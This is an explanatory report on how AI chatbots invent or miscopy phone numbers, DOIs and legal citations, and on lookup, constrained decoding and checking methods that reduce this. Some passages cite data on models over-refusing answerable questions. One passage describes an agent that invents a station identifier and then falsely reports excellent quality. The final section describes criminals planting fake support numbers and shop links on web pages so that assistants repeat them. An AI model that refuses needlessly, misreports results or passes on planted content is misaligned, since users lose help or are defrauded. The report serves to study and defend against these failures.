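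For identifiers, a developer would need to train such a classifier on phone numbers the model got right and wrong, which can be checked against registers and business directories. The training examples should include many well-known organisations whose numbers the model gets wrong, because otherwise the classifier could score well just by detecting unfamiliar names. This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have.

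### Training a model to abstain

A developer can instead change the model. One approach is to ask it many questions with known answers, then train it to say "I don't know" to the ones it usually gets wrong. Another is reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions. R-Tuning and TruthRL are published methods for training models to abstain. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, attributes an improvement in factual accuracy partly to training examples that encourage refusals.

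The work on features suggests how this training works. Ferrando and colleagues found the known-name and unknown-name features with tools trained on the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training apparently connected an existing signal to declining. The Polish models also had a strong signal, but it had almost no connection to declining.

The same finding suggests that if most of the "I don't know" examples concern obscure people and businesses, the model can do well in training by declining whenever it sees an unfamiliar name. It would then refuse to work out a small firm's web address from an obvious pattern, but still invent a direct phone number for a department of a famous bank. Training examples need to include familiar names with numbers the model has not memorised, as well as unfamiliar names with identifiers it can work out.

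Training can also make a model decline too often. Nguyen and colleagues studied ten post-trained models, which on average were set to decline about a third of the questions they should have answered. The balance between wrongly declining and wrongly answering varied widely. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several supplied passages, Llama 3.1 8B was set to decline 74% of the answerable questions and to answer only 1.6% of the unanswerable ones. On SQuAD 2.0, which uses single passages, Ministral 14B was set to decline only 4.6% of the answerable questions and to answer 51.8% of the unanswerable ones.

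A developer who reports only the fall in invented numbers could therefore make either kind of model look good. The test should include numbers that the original model reliably got right, such as national helpline numbers, and the developer should report how many of these the retrained model now declines to give. Over-refusal matters most when the model cannot look the number up. If it can, not answering from memory can trigger a search, and the user may still get the right number.

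## Looking an identifier up and carrying it into the answer unchanged

When a model hasn't memorised an identifier, software can fetch it from a register, a directory or a web page while the model composes its answer. A developer can set this up in six steps:

1. List the kinds of identifier that the model must never supply from its weights. Phone numbers, street addresses, DOIs, medical codes, and customer and order numbers all belong on the list. Identifiers that a model can work out, such as the address of a Wikipedia article, can stay off it.
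2. Choose a source for each kind. CrossRef covers most journal articles, PyPI and npm cover packages, and a company's own database covers its customers and orders. No public register lists the holders of phone numbers, so the best source is usually the organisation's own contact page. For crisis lines, a person should keep and check a short list by country.
3. Search the source with the details the user gave, such as a name and a town.
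4. Check that the record describes the right person, place or thing, and ask the user if several records fit.
5. Copy the identifier into the answer character for character.
6. Show the source and the date. A page that the software fetched today may be years old, so the answer should give the page's own date, if it has one, as well as the date of the lookup.

Research on how this goes wrong mostly concerns the search, the matching and the copying.

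### Searching with a made-up number

A model starts a lookup by writing a tool call, which names a program and the values to give it (its arguments). Sometimes an argument is itself an identifier, such as the order number that a tool needs to report an order's status. If the user hasn't given the number, the model should ask for it, but it may invent one instead.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) measures how often models call a tool without the details it needs. Each of its 3,652 questions needs a tool and comes with four prepared replies: a tool call, a request for more information, a statement that the model can't answer, and a direct answer, which is always a hallucination. The reply that the model finds most probable, after adjusting for length, counts as its choice. In 1,062 questions, the user has left out a detail that the tool requires, so the right reply is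 to ask for it, and a model that chooses the tool call is accepting a value the user never gave.

| Model | Called the tool with a detail missing (of 1,062) | Called the tool when it should (of 1,295) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,009 (95%) | 1,287 (99%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 365 (34%) | 1,116 (86%) |
| xLAM 7B | 332 (31%) | 756 (58%) |
| Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 738 (69%) | 1,261 (97%) |
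| Minitron 8B, also trained on example replies | 284 (27%) | 1,143 (88%) |
| Minitron 8B, also trained on pairs of good and bad replies | 259 (24%) | 992 (77%) |

Ross and colleagues trained the three Minitron models themselves and recommend training on pairs. By these counts, it prevented only 25 more invented arguments than training on examples, and it made the model miss 151 more of the calls it should have made. The multiple-choice format may explain some of these misses. On another benchmark, in which models write their own calls, the version trained on pairs scored 62.5%, the original 62.2%, and the version trained on examples 57.5%.

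Models in this test seldom answered from memory when they had a suitable tool. Qwen 2.5 72B did so for 11 of the 1,295 questions that needed a tool call, Llama 3.1 70B for none and xLAM 7B for 133. But these were 2024 models choosing between prepared replies, and a chatbot in ordinary use may search less readily. A developer can avoid the problem by having software run the lookup whenever a user asks for an identifier on the list.

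In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) put 72 questions about production data from simulated factories to Qwen3-32B. The questions used ordinary names, but the model's tools required internal identifiers, such as S4 for the bonding station. The model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), for instance BOND-1 instead of S4. When the tools' definitions listed the allowed values, it got all 72 right.

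The rate without the list may have been higher than 43%. Chethan also reports that only 14 of the 72 identifiers matched the database, which would mean 58 were wrong. That is 27 more than the 43% rate accounts for, and the published counts don't explain the difference. Whichever rate is right, the comparison is uneven, because without the list the model had little besides the ordinary names to work from. It shows what happens when a developer builds a tool that requires an identifier and gives the model nowhere to get one.

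An identifier invented for a tool call can also lead to a false answer that contains no identifier. While developing the system, Chethan asked about defects at the bonding station. The model searched for BOND-1, an identifier it had invented, found no records, and reported that the station's quality was excellent. The station actually had the highest defect rate on the line that week. A tool should therefore return different results for "no such station" and "no defects at this station". Chethan's finished system responds to an unknown identifier with an error and a list of the valid ones, and the model tries again.

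When there are too many valid values to list, software can check where an argument came from. *CAST* (2026), a method for training agents, counts an argument as hallucinated if it can't be traced to a user's message or a tool's output. It uses a language model to judge this, but for identifiers an ordinary program can do most of the checking by searching the conversation for the same string.

*GlucoAgent* (2026), a system that forecasts blood sugar, applies a similar rule. It issues a reference for each successful calculation and rejects any forecast that cites a reference it has not issued. Over 576 forecasts, it rejected 38 submissions for this reason, and in every affected case the model then submitted a valid one. Some of the 38 may have been copying errors rather than inventions, because each reference ends in a code that is normally 64 characters long.

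Checking only the form of a tool call would miss most invented identifiers. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that rejects calls to tools that don't exist and arguments that a tool doesn't accept, but a made-up order number of the right type would pass.

### The right tool and the wrong clinic

A search with correct arguments can still return another branch of the same clinic, another doctor with the same name, or an old page. Many of the wrong phone numbers that chatbots give probably arise this way, since most of the mismatched numbers in Seer Interactive's test seem to have come from web pages.

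Babu and Indukuri (2026) measured errors in choosing a tool separately from errors in choosing its target in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*. They gave agents built on five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about a launch when several people have that name. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but those that acted immediately chose the wrong person, file or record in 24% to 26% of runs. Agents that first had to settle who or what the user meant made no such errors.

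Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary use. Babu and Indukuri designed the tasks around confusable targets, and where a request had no single right target, they counted any action as an error. The cautious agents could also avoid errors by declining to act, and they did complete fewer tasks. An agent that asked a question every time would have scored 0% too.

Their method is still a useful model for looking up phone numbers. Each tool has a list of what the agent must identify before using it, such as a recipient. The software retrieves every plausible candidate, not just the best match, and scores how well each fits the request. If more than one remains plausible, the agent asks the user. A search for a clinic's number would return every clinic of that name, and the town, street or department would narrow the list. If two clinics remained, the chatbot could show both numbers with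 their addresses, which is often quicker for the user than answering a question.

Comparing details doesn't detect an old page, which usually has the right name and town, or a fraudulent page written to look genuine. A dated or versioned source is therefore better than an undated one, even when both give the same number. Chethan's system attaches its data version to every result, so later readers can tell whether the result is out of date.

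### How often copying changes a string

Once the right record is in the prompt, the model still has to write the identifier into its answer one token at a time. Suppose it gets each character wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that it copies T characters without an error is then

(1 − ε)^T,

a formula that Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, use for tokens. Many databases label their records with 36-character identifiers called UUIDs. At an error rate of 0.1% per character, the chance of a perfect copy is 0.999^36, or 96.5%, so about 3.5% of UUIDs will contain an error.

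| Identifier | Characters | Copies with an error at 0.1% per character | At 0.001% per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| British phone number | 11 | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| UUID | 36 | 3.5% | 0.036% |
| Code like those in *GlucoAgent*'s references | 64 | 6.2% | 0.064% |

The 0.1% rate is an illustration, and the largest current models do much better on random strings. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copy strings of 30 to 3,000 random letters, with 50 trials at each length. Almost all the copies were perfect. A model that got one letter wrong across its 50 copies at the longest length would have an error rate of 1 in 150,000 characters. At that rate, it would corrupt about one UUID in 4,200.

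The same models can fail badly on repetitive text. When asked to copy 300 letter b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often made mistakes copying long strings of two repeating symbols and lists of 200 to 500 measurements. The models did worse on strings with more exact repetition.

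Wen and colleagues suggest that models copy partly by position and partly by context. A model copying by context takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same tokens earlier in the prompt, and writes whatever came next there. This works for random text, where a short sequence seldom occurs twice, but when text repeats, the model has several places it could continue from.

Few identifiers contain long repeated runs, but a page of search results may contain many identifiers that begin the same way. Suppose a hospital's 40 departments have numbers that all start with 020 7946 0. After writing those digits, a model that copies by context will find 40 possible continuations and may copy the wrong department's number. Neither study tested this, but a developer can avoid the risk by giving the model only the matching record.

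Models also have trouble copying long lists. Haque and colleagues asked 11 open models to copy lists of 29-character decimal numbers into a program. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers in every run, which suggests an error rate far below 0.1% per character. But with lists of 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 11 models produced a complete copy in 4,400 runs. Many runs stopped early, and about half contained none of the numbers, so the failures don't fit a constant error rate per character. Haque and colleagues recommend leaving exact output to ordinary software, and the same approach suits a list of 300 customer numbers.

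### Finding one number in a phonebook

How well a model recalls an identifier from its prompt also depends on its architecture. Most large language models are Transformers, which keep information about every earlier token and can retrieve any of it. Mamba models instead keep a summary of fixed size and update it after each token, so processing long texts takes less computation. The usual explanation for their weaker recall is that the summary is too small to hold all the earlier information.

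In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested that explanation on two Mamba-2 models with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a person's name, then a phonebook of made-up names and ten-digit numbers, then a request for that person's number. Because the name came first, a model could in principle ignore every other entry and store just ten digits. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew, and earlier work had found Mamba well behind Transformers even with the name first.

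When the researchers put the word "target" in front of the right entry, the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks more than doubled. To find out why, they examined the model's gates, which control how strongly each token changes the summary. They copied the gate settings for the ten digits from a run with this marker into a run without it, and accuracy rose almost as high as it had been with the marker. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to what it had been without the marker. Strengthening the gates for those digits made recall nearly perfect.

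The summary therefore had room for the number, but the signal to store it came too late. The signal that an entry matches the requested name builds up over roughly ten layers and takes several more to affect the gates. By then, the digits have passed through some of the layers that matter most for storing them.

A developer who uses a Mamba model should test its recall on prompts as long as those the finished system will produce. The marker is less useful in practice than it looks, because software that can identify the right entry can also insert the number into the answer directly.

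### Retyping, placeholders and approved lists

The simplest way to carry an identifier into an answer is to let the model retype it from the search results. This needs no extra software, but it allows copying errors, and the model can still invent a number without looking anything up. Unlike a miscopied UUID, which almost certainly belongs to nothing, a miscopied phone number may reach a stranger.

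The model can write a placeholder label, such as {{clinic_phone}}, in place of the identifier, and software then replaces the label with the string from the database. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which records how an agent carried out a task, replaces the tool results in the recorded text with labels, and fills in fresh results whenever it repeats the task. The system replaces the longest results first, so that a short result doesn't break up a longer one that contains it. A system for phone numbers needs the same precaution if one number, such as an extension, can appear inside another.

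*LIBRA* (2026), which builds reusable tools for agents, tells its model to refer to a value by its location in a tool's output and never to copy the value itself. It also warns against using a value's appearance to decide whether it needs this treatment, because even a small whole number can identify a record.

Placeholders protect an identifier only when the model writes a label in its place. A model can still type a phone number in the middle of a sentence, so the software should check the text outside the labels for anything that resembles an identifier. It should also reject any label it has not defined. If the model sees only the label and a description, such as "main switchboard", it cannot copy the digits wrongly.

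Restricted decoding lets the model write the identifier but blocks every token that would depart from an approved list. The software arranges the list as a tree, in which strings that begin the same way share a branch. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains the basic method, which gives a probability of zero at each step to tokens that lead off the tree. *LEGIT* (2026) calls this the standard way to keep generated identifiers real.

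Suppose the approved numbers are 020 7946 0018, 020 7946 0019 and 020 7946 0121. After 020 7946 0, the model can write only 0 or 1. If it writes 0, the next digit must be 1, and the last must be 8 or 9. The software rescales the probabilities of the allowed digits so that they add up to 100%. If the model gave 8 a probability of 2% and 9 a probability of 1%, these become 67% and 33%. A digit that the model gave a very low probability can therefore end up with a fairly high one, so a developer who uses probabilities to decide when to withhold a number should record them before the rescaling.

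The list of allowed values can be too long for a service to accept. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports that OpenAI's service accepted at most 1,000 values and that Google's failed at about 120. The paper's own method prepared a list of 100,000 values in less than a tenth of a second. A list of that size can hold every American ICD-10 diagnosis code but not a national phone directory. For phone numbers, a developer can search the directory first and build the list from the few records that match.

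Placeholders and restricted decoding can only produce identifiers that are in the source, so if the source is up to date, they rule out unassigned identifiers. They can still produce misassigned ones, which belong to someone else. If the software matches the wrong branch of a clinic, a placeholder will insert that branch's number. With restricted decoding, the model still chooses which number to give from the approved list, and it can choose the wrong one.

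Restricted decoding can increase the number of misassigned identifiers. Xu and Bouyarmane had Qwen3-8B sort bank customers' questions into about 77 categories. Without restriction, 21.8% of its answers named no real category. Restricting the output to real categories eliminated these answers, but it raised the share that named a real but wrong category from 29.4% to 43.2%, while the share of right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.8%. A model is even less likely to pick the right phone number from a list if nothing in the prompt connects the number to the name.

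An approved list, like a compulsory form field, therefore needs a "not found" option for when no record fits. The software can also attach the name and address from the same record to each number, so that a caller who asked for the Leeds branch and sees a York address can notice the mistake before dialling.

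## Checking an identifier before anyone uses it

An identifier that software has looked up can still belong to the wrong branch, and one in a forwarded email may come from a model that looked nothing up. A separate check can catch both errors before anyone dials or clicks. There are five possible checks, and each proves more than the one above it:

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
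|---|---|---|
| The format is valid | the string could be an identifier of this kind | almost any invention, since models reproduce formats well |
| The check digit fits | the digits are consistent with one another | one random invention in ten |
| The identifier exists | it belongs to something | it may belong to something else |
| It belongs to the right entity | a source links it to the person, place or record in question | the source may be old or false |
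| It is in use today | the right party answers, or the right page loads | very little |

A failure at any stage usually ends the checking, so it makes sense to start with the easiest checks. Checks on format, check digit and existence can only rule an identifier out, so a caller also needs the last two stages.

Even a format check can go wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers did not lead to any work. Its program had read DOIs from PDF files, where the space after a DOI often disappears, so it looked up strings such as a valid DOI with "URLhttps" attached. Of the 939 citations it flagged, at least 652 led to the cited work and none was invented. The corrected audit read the papers' source files and found that 0.14% of references were invented. A checker should record the exact string it looked up so a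 person can see whether the program altered it.

### Working out a check digit

The ISBN 978-0-306-40615-7 shows how a check digit works. Multiply the first twelve digits by 1 and 3 in turn, and add the results:

9×1 + 7×3 + 8×1 + 0×3 + 3×1 + 0×3 + 6×1 + 4×3 + 0×1 + 6×3 + 1×1 + 5×3

The last digit of an ISBN-13 is calculated from the first twelve, so a reader can test the number before looking it up. The reader multiplies the twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the results. The check digit is the number from 0 to 9 that brings this total to a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7, the total is 9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 = 93, so the final 7 is correct. A failed test shows that the ISBN is invalid, but a fabricated number can pass by chance, so the reader should also find the ISBN in a library catalogue and confirm that it belongs to the cited book.

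The check digit brings the total up to a multiple of 10, so here it is 7, because 93 + 7 = 100. For any twelve digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits works, so a random final digit passes one time in ten.

The formula catches every error in a single digit. It misses swaps of neighbouring digits that differ by 5, because a swap changes the total by twice the difference between the digits, and a change of 10 leaves the total a multiple of 10. This ISBN contains such a pair, 6 and 1, and swapping them gives 978-0-306-40165-7, which also passes.

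An invented ISBN always passes the check-digit test if the model calculates the final digit correctly or runs a program that does. Even a real ISBN with the right title may be the wrong one, because the hardcover, paperback and e-book of the same work have different numbers.

### How many inventions survive an existence check

Suppose a model supplies 1,000 identifiers, of which 900 are right and 100 are invented, and that all the right ones pass an existence check. The number of inventions that also pass depends on how crowded the range is:

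| Assumption | Identifiers that pass | Inventions among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of invented DOIs happen to exist | 901 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 60% of invented phone numbers are in use | 960 | 60 | 6.3% |

Both percentages are assumptions. The phone number percentage roughly matches the FCC's figures for US carriers, but the DOI percentage is often far too low. At the rate in the Linardon study (21 of 33), 64 of the 964 DOIs that pass the check would be invented, and the check would be no better for DOIs than for phone numbers.

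Published reference lists show the same weakness. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* describes 41 real works cited with a faulty DOI or arXiv number. The identifier led to a different work in 30 cases, and a DOI failed to resolve in only five.

Comparing names catches such errors. In a legal example from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a ChatGPT model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* as 995 F.2d 348, a real citation that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

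A correct identifier can also appear in a false reference. One survey paper cited Self-Refine, a real paper, with its correct arXiv number but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title, so only the number was worth keeping.

Anyone checking a phone number has to compare it with the number on the organisation's own contact page, and can confirm that the line still works only by calling it.

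### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues tested whether models could find and replace their own broken links. They gave 435 ExpertQA questions to three models that could search the web and call urlhealth, the team's link checker. The models could check their links, replace the rejected ones and check again. If urlhealth can't determine whether a page exists, it labels the link "unknown".

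| Model | Non-resolving links without the checker | With the checker | Links labelled unknown | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 4.1 |

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The links in the first column appear to come from the study's main test, which counted every page the search tool returned. If so, part of the drop comes from comparing raw search results with links that the models chose to cite. GPT-5.1's starting rate is also nearly twice the 8.5% it had on the full set of questions, which is odd because urlhealth counts fewer kinds of error as failures.

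Rao and colleagues also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were hallucinated in this experiment. Every hallucinated link is also non-resolving, so this seems inconsistent with the 0.6% non-resolving rate, but the two percentages probably have different bases. The 1.8% is a share of all 4,829 links that GPT-5.1 proposed, including those it dropped after the checker rejected them, while the 0.6% is a share of the links in its final answers.

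This explanation fits Claude less well. About 0.5% of all the links it proposed were dead or hallucinated, compared with 0.8% of those in its final answers. Both figures can be right only if Claude also dropped well over a thousand links that the checker had not rejected. Even if the 0.6% for GPT-5.1 is a mistake and its final answers were no better than its proposals, 2.4% of its links would fail to resolve, still far below 16.0%.

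The links labelled unknown matter more than this discrepancy. They make up 10% to 20% of the total, mostly because websites block or limit automated requests. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links from the uncorrected answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share of unknown links were dead after correction, they would add between 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points to each model's rate. The true rates would then be roughly 1.5% to 3%, not the "under 1%" in the study's summary.

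A model also has to act on the checker's results. In a preliminary run, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had rejected. Some questions took as many as 14 rounds, 48 hallucinated links remained, and 7.5% of the links in the final answers were not live. A developer can avoid this by having software delete every rejected link. Also deleting links marked unknown would be a mistake, since most of them lead to working sites.

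The experiment did not test whether the replacement links supported the models' claims.

### Pages that load without the content

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) cites an early study in which about 29% of dead links were soft 404s, "not found" pages returned with the success code 200. That study detected them by requesting a second, random address on the same site. If the site responds to the random address in the same way, its success code is not evidence that the original link works.

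According to *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, this method can't catch parked domains, where a placeholder page, often full of advertising, has replaced the original site. Other pages, such as a shop page that contains only the word "Loading", arrive nearly empty because they need a browser to fill them in. Of 4,560 responses with a success code, the paper's automatic sorting put 354 in this group and 3,575 in the group with real content. The sample included test requests as well as ordinary pages, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is on the web.

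*SemLink* (2026) also covers sites that redirect visitors to a general homepage when an article is gone. It proposes comparing the meaning of the linked page with that of the text around the link. Identifiers are simpler to check, because a program can search the page for the phone number or paper title. If the page loaded fully but the string is missing, the page doesn't confirm the identifier. If the page came back empty, the result should be "not checked".

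### Reference checkers at journals and conferences

Publishers have begun to screen references automatically. Library Learning Space (2025) reports that Springer Nature introduced a tool across nearly all its journals and books that flags manuscripts with many irrelevant references for staff to review. Because the tool checks relevance, an invented reference on the right subject might pass. Nature's news team (2026) analysed more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers with Grounded AI, a company whose Veracity tool looks for invalid references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that final checks at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

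Badalova and Mayr also tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, such as a wrong DOI or a work they couldn't trace.

| Checker | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
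| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best checkers caught almost every bad reference, but they also flagged about half of the valid ones. Misread PDFs caused some of these false alarms, and gaps in the databases caused others. *CheckIfExist* (2026), for example, describes a tool that compares each reference with three databases, so the tool can't confirm a work that is missing from all three. HalRef is built for papers in one conference's layout, which may explain its poor result on other documents.

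False alarms are a bigger problem when invented references are rare. At the 0.14% rate in the corrected audit of survey papers, 10,000 references would include about 14 invented ones. A checker with RefChecker's error rates would flag nearly all of those, but also about 5,000 sound references. Denny and colleagues found the same problem in computing education papers, where most of the suspicious references turned out to be valid variants or to have incorrect details or other ordinary irregularities.

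Asking a chatbot to check the references doesn't solve this. The Decoder reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of all legitimate citations in tests of CiteAudit, a dedicated checker. Rao and colleagues report that CiteAudit was 97% accurate on artificial test cases and 90% on real ones.

A checker is useful for deciding which references a person should read first. An editor who rejected every paper with a flagged reference would mostly punish authors for citing obscure work. The checker should show the closest record it found and keep "not found" separate from "not checked".

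### Checking citations in court

American lawyers can look up case citations in CourtListener, a free database. Its operator, Free Law Project, also offers an automatic lookup (*Citation Lookup and Verification API*) that covers about 18 million citations. Commercial checkers build on this lookup. LawNext's *LawDroid launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a trial in which one of these checkers caught the cases the reviewer had invented. It also rejected real cases that had only a number from Westlaw, a subscription database, and others whose names the brief had abbreviated.

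Liu and colleagues measured such errors on a larger scale. They inserted mistakes into excerpts from real appeal briefs and gave AI agents access to legal databases and web search. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the mistakes, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found 62.8% of the mistakes, and 76.1% of its flags were right. Half of the excerpts contained a mistake, so a larger share of flags would be false in ordinary briefs, where mistakes are rarer.

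Most of the agents found over 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. They did worst on page references within a case, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Missing records also caused false alarms. Of 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better because it often looked elsewhere before deciding.

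The agents also found more than ten human errors in briefs written before 2022. One brief gave 216 F.3d 659 for a case at 276 F.3d 659, according to a summary by the same team, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* A single wrong digit looks the same whether a lawyer or a model wrote it, so a checker can't show who made the mistake.

Checking a case is easier in Canada because CanLII, a free database, covers courts in every jurisdiction. One Canadian tribunal said that a person can check whether a case exists with a simple search there. But CanLII doesn't allow automated agents, so a person has to do the search.

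*10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that, from the start of 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves in the Tenth Circuit, a US appeals court, must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. If they don't comply, the court can strike out a filing, dismiss an appeal or impose a fine. Some software now keeps evidence of such checks. *Clearbrief launches Cite Check Report* (LawNext, 2025) describes a report that lets a reviewer record why they dismissed a warning.

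### Checking by hand

A person can check one identifier without special tools. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes how its researchers checked suspicious references in 2,950 papers. They followed any link or identifier and searched for the title if that didn't lead to the work. They called a reference hallucinated only if they found no matching work, or if at least two details, such as the title and the authors, were wrong. This rule protects careful authors from accusation. Someone about to use an identifier should be stricter and reject anything they can't confirm.

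A short routine is enough for most identifiers:

1. For a phone number or address, find the organisation's website without using the chatbot's link, for example from a bill or a bank card. Open the contact page for the right branch and copy the details from there.
2. For a paper, type doi.org/ and the DOI into a browser, then compare the title, first author and year. If the DOI fails, search for the exact title in quotation marks.
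3. For a book or court case, look up the number in a library catalogue or case database, and compare the title and edition or the names of the parties.
4. For a link, read enough of the page to find the fact it is supposed to support.
5. If the identifier remains unconfirmed, don't use it. If a call to an unconfirmed number is unavoidable, ask who has answered before giving a name, a booking reference or an account number.

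## When a wrong identifier reaches a criminal or a stranger

A caller who reaches a stranger can soon discover the mistake by asking who has answered, but a criminal will claim to be the airline or bank. Criminals can get a chatbot to send people to them by planting a false phone number or link on web pages that the chatbot finds when it searches, or by registering a web domain or package name that models tend to invent. Strangers such as James Gray have done nothing to attract the calls and have few ways to stop them.

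### False support lines

In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that Perplexity had given a fraudulent call centre's number as the official Emirates hotline. When asked about booking a British Airways flight, Perplexity gave the same number and described it as a "commonly used" reservations line. Google's AI Overviews also gave several false numbers for Emirates, with instructions for booking. The assistants had copied the numbers from pages that criminals had written for them to find. Qi Deng, who led the research, said this was "not the model hallucinating a random phone number".

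Some of these pages were on hacked government and university websites, and others were on sites where anyone can post, such as YouTube and Yelp. The pages matched the wording of likely questions and set out answers that a model could easily summarise. Criminals have long planted false numbers in search results, but a list of results lets the user compare sources, while an assistant may give only one number.

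Aurascape sells security for AI systems. Its examples show that assistants have repeated planted numbers, but not how often. Gizmodo could not reproduce the result in a quick test. Perplexity declined to give the reporter any number for Emirates, said that many of the numbers online belonged to third-party agencies, and referred the reporter to the airline's website. Perplexity may have changed its system after the report, or its answers may vary.

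Checking a number against the page the assistant cites, as Seer Interactive did, doesn't catch this kind of fraud, because a planted number appears on that page. A more useful warning sign appears in Aurascape's example, where two competing airlines seemed to share a reservations line. Before showing a support number, software could check whether it is also listed for unrelated companies and, if so, withhold it.

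### Dark Sourcery and the companies' replies

In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a much larger operation. Their system had detected attacks by criminals on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Delta, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. That count doesn't measure how many of the brands a chatbot gave false details for, or how often. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) gives the campaign's name as Dark Sourcery and lists false email addresses and links as well as phone numbers.

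According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), thousands of new posts appear every day, and some disguise the phone number with emojis or unusual characters. A filter that looks for ordinary digits misses these numbers, but a language model can still read them, so the filter should first convert such characters to plain digits. Removing the posts is not enough, because cached copies, such as those on archive.org, still supply the false numbers.

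The researchers contacted some of the impersonated companies. Most replied that nobody had broken into their systems, so they were neither able to fix the problem nor responsible for it. Google classified the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed the report because a model's answers vary, so the results were not reproducible.

OpenAI's reason is weak for a service with so many users. If an assistant gives a planted number in one answer out of 50, a reviewer who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, but about 2,000 of every 100,000 people who ask will get it. Researchers can make such reports harder to dismiss by stating how many times they asked, how many answers contained the false number, and which pages the assistant had read. Google's reply is narrower than the *Globes* headline suggests, because it covers which reports qualify for a reward,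 not who is liable for a caller's losses.

### How a traveller reaches a false airline

In a case published in October 2026, Marcia Hannon needed to change flights for a group of six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The Swiss International Air Lines number on their tickets was disconnected, and 47 people were ahead of her in the airline's online chat. After more than an hour she searched Google, called the number it displayed and reached a man at once. He emailed her a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo, which she signed. American Express then notified her of a $4,500 charge from a merchant unrelated to the airline. It had already flagged the charge as suspicious, and caught it before it went through.

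Couch-Friedman (2026), in *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google*, recounts Hannon's case and warns that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode present such numbers as official. She doesn't say whether Hannon's number came from an AI answer or an ordinary search result. She reports that criminals hide PDF files full of false numbers on the hacked websites of universities, charities and museums, and that banks are becoming less willing to refund victims. As a consumer advocate, she hears mainly from people who have lost money, so we can't tell from her cases how common the fraud is.

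The disconnected number on the tickets also contributed, because it led Hannon to use a search engine, where a planted number appeared. Airlines and banks could prevent some of these losses by forwarding calls made to old numbers for several years, especially numbers they have printed on tickets and cards.

Criminals also target people who are trying to report a fraud. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found planted phone numbers in search results for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support. These were not chatbot answers, but an assistant that reads the same results could repeat the numbers. A false support line is particularly dangerous to someone who has just lost money, because they are in a hurry and expect to give account details.

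### Shops that imitate other shops

Planted links can lead to fake shops as well as fake support lines. In November 2026, the company Podqi published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked them where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, posed as one that had closed, or sold imitations. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

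Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. If Podqi asked each chatbot the same number of questions, about one in 20 of all the answers recommended a risky site.

ChatGPT warned about the risky sites in 24% of cases, compared with an average of 9%. On the same assumption, Perplexity and Gemini together did so in about 3%. Gemini's low rate of risky sites therefore doesn't mean it was good at recognising them once they appeared in an answer.

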